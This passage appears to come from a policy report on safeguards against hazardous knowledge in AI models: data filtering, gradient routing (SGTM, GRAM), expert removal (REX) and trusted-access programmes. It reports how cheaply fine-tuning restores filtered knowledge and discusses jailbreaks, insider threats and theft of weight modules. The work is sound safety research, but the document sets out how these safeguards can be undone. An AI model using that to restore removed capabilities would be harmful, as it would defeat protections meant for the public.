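$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well}}$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with the stricter token filter and about 30-fold with a filter that removed whole documents. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It was likely to answer an everyday health question with nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a kind of bacteria.

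The slowdown grew with the size of the model. This is encouraging, because one might expect a larger model to learn more from whatever the filter missed. But Kimi K3 has more than 1,000 times as many weights as the largest model in the study, and the trend may not hold at that size.

Rathi and Radford also trained the largest models on medical text until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model did. Undoing the stricter token filter took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, the milder token filter three times as much, and the document filter only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for filtering documents, but the two teams compared it with different unlearning methods, and O'Brien's team measured how many questions the models answered correctly.

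After the same refusal training, the model trained with the stricter token filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it, but Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. The document-filtered model learned this distinction badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

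### Protein models and the effect of scale

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers typically publish the models' weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data as a safeguard.

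The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins, then compared their predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter and by only 0.071 with one. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. The filter therefore limited the improvement in viral predictions without harming the rest, and its effect grew with scale, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments. The effect was uneven across virus families, and the researchers could be confident that the filter had made the largest model's predictions worse only for retroviruses.

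Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until they predicted viral sequences as well as the unfiltered models did. The table shows how much computation this took, in units of $10^{18}$ calculations. The first two costs are based on the price of computation that the researchers used for the largest model.

| Size of the model | Computation to restore the viral score | Approximate cost |
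|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million weights | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion weights | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with a trillion weights would cost between $16,000 and $26,000. This is a rough guess, because it extrapolates to a model more than 300 times larger and of a different kind. Most hobbyists could not afford the attack at that price, but an organised group easily could.

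These costs do not include finding the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues still see some hope in controlling data, because their models learned about a family of viruses mainly from that family's own sequences. An attacker who could not get those sequences would have trouble making up for them with other data.

### Where filtering has done little

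OpenAI filtered some biology content out of the training data for gpt-oss before its worst-case study of the model, but Casper and colleagues list this among the cases where filtering was ineffective. They cannot say exactly why it worked less well than in Deep Ignorance, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to find it.

Anthropic's results were also modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained a model from scratch. Its score on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. The company describes this as a 33 per cent reduction because it counts only the score above chance, which fell by 2.9 points from 8.7. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to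 lose, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the same filter would affect a more capable model.

Anthropic's work also showed how hard it is to choose a good filter in advance. Of its six types of classifier, the one that was most accurate on artificial examples needed too much computation to run on all the training data. Chen and colleagues instead used it to recheck documents that a less demanding classifier had flagged. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter at all. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial examples. A developer may discover that a filter doesn't work only at the end of an expensive training run.

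Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow topics within a field, and for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency almost anywhere and needs no special facts to act on it.

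Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering training data can limit a model's skill at cyberattack without also limiting its skill at cyberdefence. Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model was still very good at writing exploits, which isn't encouraging. Much of that ability presumably came from ordinary programming data, which no developer wants to filter out.

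Some developers do not yet filter for hazardous knowledge. In November 2026, Reflection AI described filtering Beam's training data for personal data, sexual content and duplicated text, and said it was leaving filters for individual harms to future models.

### Can reasoning replace missing facts?

Filtering relies on the assumption that a model will lack a hazardous ability if the relevant documents are left out of its training data. A strong enough model might work out what it has not read. Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter.

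In protein models, part of the ability did return that way. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, and its predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63 per cent of the gap caused by filtering on one set of tests and 33 per cent on another. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still performed clearly better.

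A result from Claude Mythos 5 suggests that general-purpose models can predict unpublished biological results by reasoning. Anthropic tested the model on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The test used unpublished measurements of variants developed by the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task, but Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein language models using biological reasoning alone.

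The model could not have looked up the answers, so it must have applied more general knowledge to new cases. But nobody had filtered its training data the way O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs. The data probably included a lot about these viruses and about proteins in general, and a model trained without any of that might have done badly. Anthropic also says that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The result is therefore good evidence that leaving out examples of a task does not prevent a model from doing it, but much weaker evidence that a model could still do the task if the whole field were left out.

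Whether a model can work out a missing fact also depends on the kind of fact. It can't work out the year an organisation was founded by reasoning alone, because it could as easily have been another year. A protein's behaviour follows from chemistry, so a model that understands chemistry well has a basis for inferring it. Many laboratory details fall in between, because a scientist could narrow them down to a few possibilities and then test those.

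A small calculation shows how quickly the protection could disappear. Suppose that a task depends on four facts that a filter has removed, and that a model can work out each of them independently with probability $r$. Its chance of getting all four is

$$r^4$$

If $r$ is 20 per cent, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. If a better model raises $r$ to 80 per cent, the chance rises to 41 per cent. These values are invented, but the same pattern could make a filter look very effective on one generation of models and fail on a later one, even if the data stayed the same. Deep Ignorance used a fairly weak model with no chatbot training, so its results do not show how a strong reasoning model would cope with the same gaps.

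### What legitimate researchers lose

Filters often remove the knowledge that biologists most want. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 helped the company's protein designers do parts of their work about ten times as fast, and that nine of the 14 drug targets in one study yielded strong candidates. These are the company's figures for its own product, and the candidates are not yet drugs. Still, a model trained without virology would be less useful for work on vaccines and on gene therapies that rely on viruses.

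A classifier causes the same kind of loss, but a developer can correct it without retraining the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. A developer that removed too much from the training data would have to train the model further or start again, so precision matters more in a data filter. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless chose to remove too much so that they would miss less hazardous text. Token filtering removes less useful text, but it can leave a model unable to tell one part of a forbidden field from another. Rathi and Radford's filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

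How much the lost knowledge matters depends on who uses the model. Most people never ask about viral genetics, and a filtered model would serve them just as well. For an open-weight model, filtering may be worth the loss to specialists because the developer has few other safeguards that last. On a hosted model, classifiers and identity checks can restrict the knowledge to people who need it, so there is less reason to remove it.

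If an attacker can restore the knowledge a filter left out for tens of dollars, a developer can do the same for legitimate users such as a vaccine laboratory. When Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing knowledge to their largest protein model and then trained it for a practical task, it performed almost exactly like an unfiltered model. A restored copy would need the same protection as an unfiltered model, because its weights would hold the same knowledge.

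## Can one model be divided so that only approved users reach the hazardous part?

Computer security experts recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving each user only the access their task requires. In a hospital's computer system, for example, a receptionist can change appointments but not prescriptions. General-purpose AI models don't normally work this way. Everyone uses the same weights, so the model's knowledge of virology is present whether the user is designing a vaccine or writing a speech.

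A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, omitting data that the group does not need. Roland and colleagues call this the gold standard, but each combination of permitted fields needs its own training run. A cheaper option is to train one base model on filtered data, then further train a copy for each hazardous field. The developer pays for the most expensive stage only once but still has to keep several models running, including those that few people use. Researchers have therefore tried to build a single model with parts the developer can switch off.

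### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. For each text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust every weight to improve the prediction. As a result, hazardous and general knowledge become mixed together in the same weights.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control where the learning goes. The developer labels the training data and decides which weights each kind of text may change. In simplified form, text $z$ changes weight $\theta_j$ by

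$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta \, m_j(z) \, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's error in predicting the text, $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $m_j(z)$ is a mask, usually 0 or 1. Suppose the mask for virology papers is 1 for a small reserved group of weights and 0 for all others. Training on those papers can then change only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of virology and leave the rest in place.

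The method depends on labels, which are never perfect across billions of documents. The classifier in the Deep Ignorance experiment could catch 98 per cent of hazardous biology documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If a data filter misses a document, the model learns from it as from any other. Gradient routing tolerates missing labels better than filtering does because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the labelled virology papers have trained the reserved weights, unlabelled ones mostly change those weights too.

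### SGTM and missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this effect with a version of gradient routing called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). They reserved a small part of every layer for the knowledge they wanted to remove, and treated three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
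- Text labelled as harmless passes through with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- Text with no clear label trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, so those 144 million tokens could change any weight. After they removed the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

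A more realistic test aimed to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a filter that left out biology articles and a stricter one that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and better than the strictly filtered one at the neighbouring subjects. It needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same level of general knowledge.

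Removal with SGTM was also hard to undo. When the researchers retrained the models on biology, a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method, recovered in 50 steps. The SGTM model took 350 steps, as did the strictly filtered model. Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology text, about two-thirds of the amount in the original training data.

These models were too small to give meaningful results on a test such as WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted biology text, not what they could help someone do. The researchers also expect SGTM to share a weakness of filtering, which is that a user can paste the missing information into a prompt.

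### GRAM and its switches

SGTM sets aside one part of the network. The method that Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a separate part for each hazardous field. Every MLP layer, the kind of layer that stores most facts, gets one large core and several small modules. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

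Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to the layer, $E_i$ is the core or one of the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 when $E_i$ is on and 0 when it is off. The core, $E_1$, is always on.

The model trains on small batches of text, and each batch's label determines which parts of the model are on and which parts training changes. For a batch from a hazardous field, the core and that field's module are on. Training always changes the module, but in the main experiment it changed the core only half the time. Letting hazardous text change the core more often makes the model better at the field but leaves more of that knowledge in the core when the module is off. For a batch of ordinary text, the core is on and learns as usual. For one in five of these batches, a randomly chosen module is also on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

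Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training an ordinary model needs to predict a subject equally well}}{\text{the ordinary model's full training}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through training. The ratio for a removed subject does not usually fall to zero, because much of a model's ability to predict a virology paper comes from training on ordinary English.

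In a small test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics switched on, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. With a different topic switched on, stories about deadlines scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering, so GRAM removed slightly more of that topic.

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The core learned from 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other code, while each field had about 40 million tokens. GRAM did roughly as well as separate filtered models at keeping general knowledge and the chosen field, and at removing the other fields.

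GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when half of the training data had no labels. In that case, the removed fields had a compute ratio of 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering had left the unlabelled hazardous text in the ordinary training data.

The tampering test was fairly mild. Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about half a million tokens from the removed field, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did and much better than an unlearning method, but Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with far more data or computing power could recover part of the knowledge.

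A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in most of the tests. The developer trains a base model without the hazardous text, then trains a small add-on called an adapter for each field. The adapters generally performed worse when several were on at once, and the method removed much less hazardous knowledge when labels were missing. GRAM is therefore most useful to a developer with incomplete labels or with customers who need several fields.

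### Sixteen access profiles from one training run

A model with four on/off switches has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible access profiles. The table shows how a developer might use some of them.

| User | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics | Private code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | off | off | off | off |
| Vaccine laboratory | on | off | off | off |
| Reactor designer | off | off | on | off |
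| Security team at a reactor | off | on | on | off |
| The developer's own security engineers | off | on | off | on |

Producing all 16 profiles would take 16 training runs with filtering, but only one with GRAM. Suppose each run cost $100 million. Filtering would then cost $1.6 billion, and each extra field would double that, whereas GRAM would need only one more small module per field.

Roland and colleagues report a fivefold saving because they compared five profiles, one with only the core and four that each added a single field. They also switched on all four modules together, a combination that never occurred in training, and the model did as well on virology as before. They did not train 16 filtered models to check every combination. In the test on children's stories, they increased the number of modules to 20, and the model still separated the topics, though somewhat less well.

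On a hosted model, the server would turn modules on or off according to the user's account. A jailbreak can change how a model responds to a request, but it can't turn on a module that the server has turned off. This is an advantage over refusals and classifiers.

The separation improved with size in tests from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed fields, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. However, Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and the largest GRAM model gave an unusual result for the field it was supposed to keep. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest model tested. The experiments also stopped before post-training, which could weaken the separation.

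### REX and models that already exist

SGTM and GRAM require the developer to train a model from scratch. REX, which Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory published in October 2026, works on a model that has already learned the hazardous knowledge. The model must be a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In Qwen3.5, the router sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in each layer.

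REX moves the knowledge in five steps:

1. The developer counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for ordinary text. In each layer, the developer copies the eight experts with the largest difference and weakens the originals. The copies are the removable experts.
2. The developer trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the removable experts, and ordinary text changes only the original ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the removable experts.
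3. The developer takes out the removable experts and uses a light version of RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge in the rest of the model.
4. The developer puts the removable experts back for post-training, so that they absorb most of whatever the model learns about the hazardous field.
5. The developer removes them again from the public version and keeps the full version for approved users.

On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, taking out the removable experts before post-training lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent. Approved users would keep those experts and lose little, since the original model scored 83.2 per cent. The table shows the results after further training on 250 million tokens.

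| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology, before further training | After 250 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Best unlearning method (RMU) | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, experts present during training and then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, experts removed before training | 32.4% | 63.0% |

The 42.8 per cent figure applies to a developer who follows all five steps. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the removable experts, so 63.0 per cent is a better guide to what happens when other people train it further. This is still well below the 78.3 per cent for RMU, but much closer to the original model's score than to guessing. The training text also contained no life-science material. A deliberate attacker would use biology papers and probably recover more.

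RMU, the clean-up in step 3, accounts for much of the initial drop. When Jin and colleagues removed the experts without it, Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9 per cent, almost exactly the score the cleaned model returned to after further training. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, scoring 64.3 per cent without the clean-up and 64.6 per cent after clean-up and further training. In these two models, further training seems to have undone the clean-up but not the removal of the experts. The third model they tested, Gemma 4, recovered less.

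REX did better in cybersecurity. The public version of Qwen3.5 scored 28.2 per cent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions before further training and 27.3 per cent after training with the experts present. The best unlearning method ended at 40.6 per cent. Even after training without the experts, the REX model reached only 35.9 per cent, compared with 57.6 per cent for the original model.

The public version loses some general knowledge. Jin and colleagues report that removing the biology experts changed Qwen3.5's score on a broad test by less than three points, but this compares the two REX versions. The original model scored 82.4 and the public version scored 77.2, a drop of 5.2 points. Most of the loss was in biology and health, subjects that many doctors and students would want.

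### Choosing between the methods

| | SGTM | GRAM | REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | From the start of training | From the start of training | After training, on a mixture-of-experts model |
| Main cost | 5 to 6% more computation | Up to 10% more active weights in the MLP layers | Extra training and some loss of general knowledge |
| Resistance to tampering | Equal to strict filtering; seven times as many steps as RMU | Similar to filtering, in a mild test | Better than unlearning, but partly undone by harmless training |
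| Largest model tested | 254 million weights | 5 billion weights | 35 billion weights |

The tampering results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. GRAM looks most suitable for a developer about to train a new model for several groups of users, because it is the only one of the three tested on many combinations. REX is the practical choice for a developer who has already paid for a large model, but it has the weakest separation because it has to move knowledge already spread through the network.

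All three methods have trouble with knowledge that is both hazardous and widely useful. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for any method to separate two abilities that overlap heavily. As with data filtering, the overlap makes a module for cyberattack harder to define than one for virology.

### Trusted access as it works now

Developers already give approved users more access than the public gets, mostly by relaxing safeguards rather than dividing the model. Anthropic researchers worked on both SGTM and GRAM, but the company still uses classifiers to separate Fable from Mythos, which share the same weights.

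According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI began in April 2026 to shift its approach to cybersecurity from restricting what its models can do towards checking who uses their most sensitive abilities. It planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue as general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red as models specially trained for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Blue more bluntly, as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. In testing, the Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95 per cent of requests for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI built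 it by training GPT-5.6 Sol further. This resembles making a specialised copy of a base model, except that the base model already had substantial cyber skills.

Access to newer models is narrower. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, and only Red users get fewer refusals, according to OpenAI's table of permissions. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires a separate approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the model to a small number of customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the limits users set for a security test, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

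Individuals and organisations can apply for OpenAI's cyber programme. Under rules that predate the two tiers, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the planned work and the risks, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. The rules also banned users from reselling access or passing it on to customers. In August, OpenAI allowed companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike to build the models into security products and services, so some people now benefit from the models without going through OpenAI's checks themselves.

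Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program in October. According to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), qualifying security professionals can apply for one of three tiers, depending on their work. Every tier provides Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with classifiers that block less than those on the public versions, which block most cybersecurity work.

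For biology, OpenAI mainly approves organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and their connection to the organisation, and to describe research that fits its mission, such as developing vaccines or diagnostic tests. The terms call for regular reviews of who has access, background checks on staff where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI relies largely on applicants' own declarations that they have these controls, although it can request further evidence.

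OpenAI keeps its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, in a separate programme. In May 2026, the company began sponsoring access for vetted outside developers of pandemic-preparedness tools and offered early access to federal agencies (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*).

### Where the point of failure moves

If these programmes used a divided model, a jailbreak of the public version would expose much less. With a cybersecurity module switched off, Fable 5 would have lacked most of the Mythos abilities that officials feared its bypass had exposed. But the developer would still have the full model, and attackers would have more reason to target the people and systems with access to it.

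A user's identity is easier to check than their intent. Checking qualifications alone would not have stopped the trained researchers in Anthropic's five biology cases, and checking the account holder would have missed those who used a platform that resold access.

Approving more organisations also creates more chances for one of them to fail. Suppose that a developer approves 2,000 organisations, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker in through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. These numbers are invented. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

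$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

If every approved organisation can use all four modules, there is an 86 per cent chance that an attacker reaches all four fields. If each organisation gets only the one module it needs, and each module goes to 500 organisations, the chance that an attacker reaches any particular field falls to 39 per cent, and the chance of reaching all four in the same year falls to about 2.4 per cent. The chance of reaching at least one is still 86 per cent, and the developer can reduce that only by approving fewer organisations or checking them better. Approving only 50 organisations would reduce it to about 5 per cent, but thousands of legitimate researchers and defenders would have no access.

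Least privilege helps most here, but current programmes apply it only in part. They separate cybersecurity from biology, yet a single approval can cover a wide range of work within either field. Finer modules could limit the damage from a stolen account, if researchers find a way to separate such closely related knowledge.

A stolen account is also less dangerous than a stolen model, because the developer can still monitor the account and close it. Under OpenAI's rules, some safeguards stay on even for approved users, which gives the company another chance to notice misuse.

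The developer's own employees are harder to guard against because some need the full weights to train and repair the model. Dividing the model would help protect those weights from a dishonest employee or an outside thief only if the developer stored the modules separately and let fewer people reach them.

Separate storage could also make theft quicker. If the developer had published the core as an open-weight model, a thief would need only the missing module. In the experiment with 800 million weights, each GRAM module was about 6 per cent of the size of the ordinary model. For a model as large as Kimi K3, a module in the same proportion would take up about 172 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Copying it at one megabyte a second would take two days instead of a month for the whole model, so the developer would have much less time to notice.
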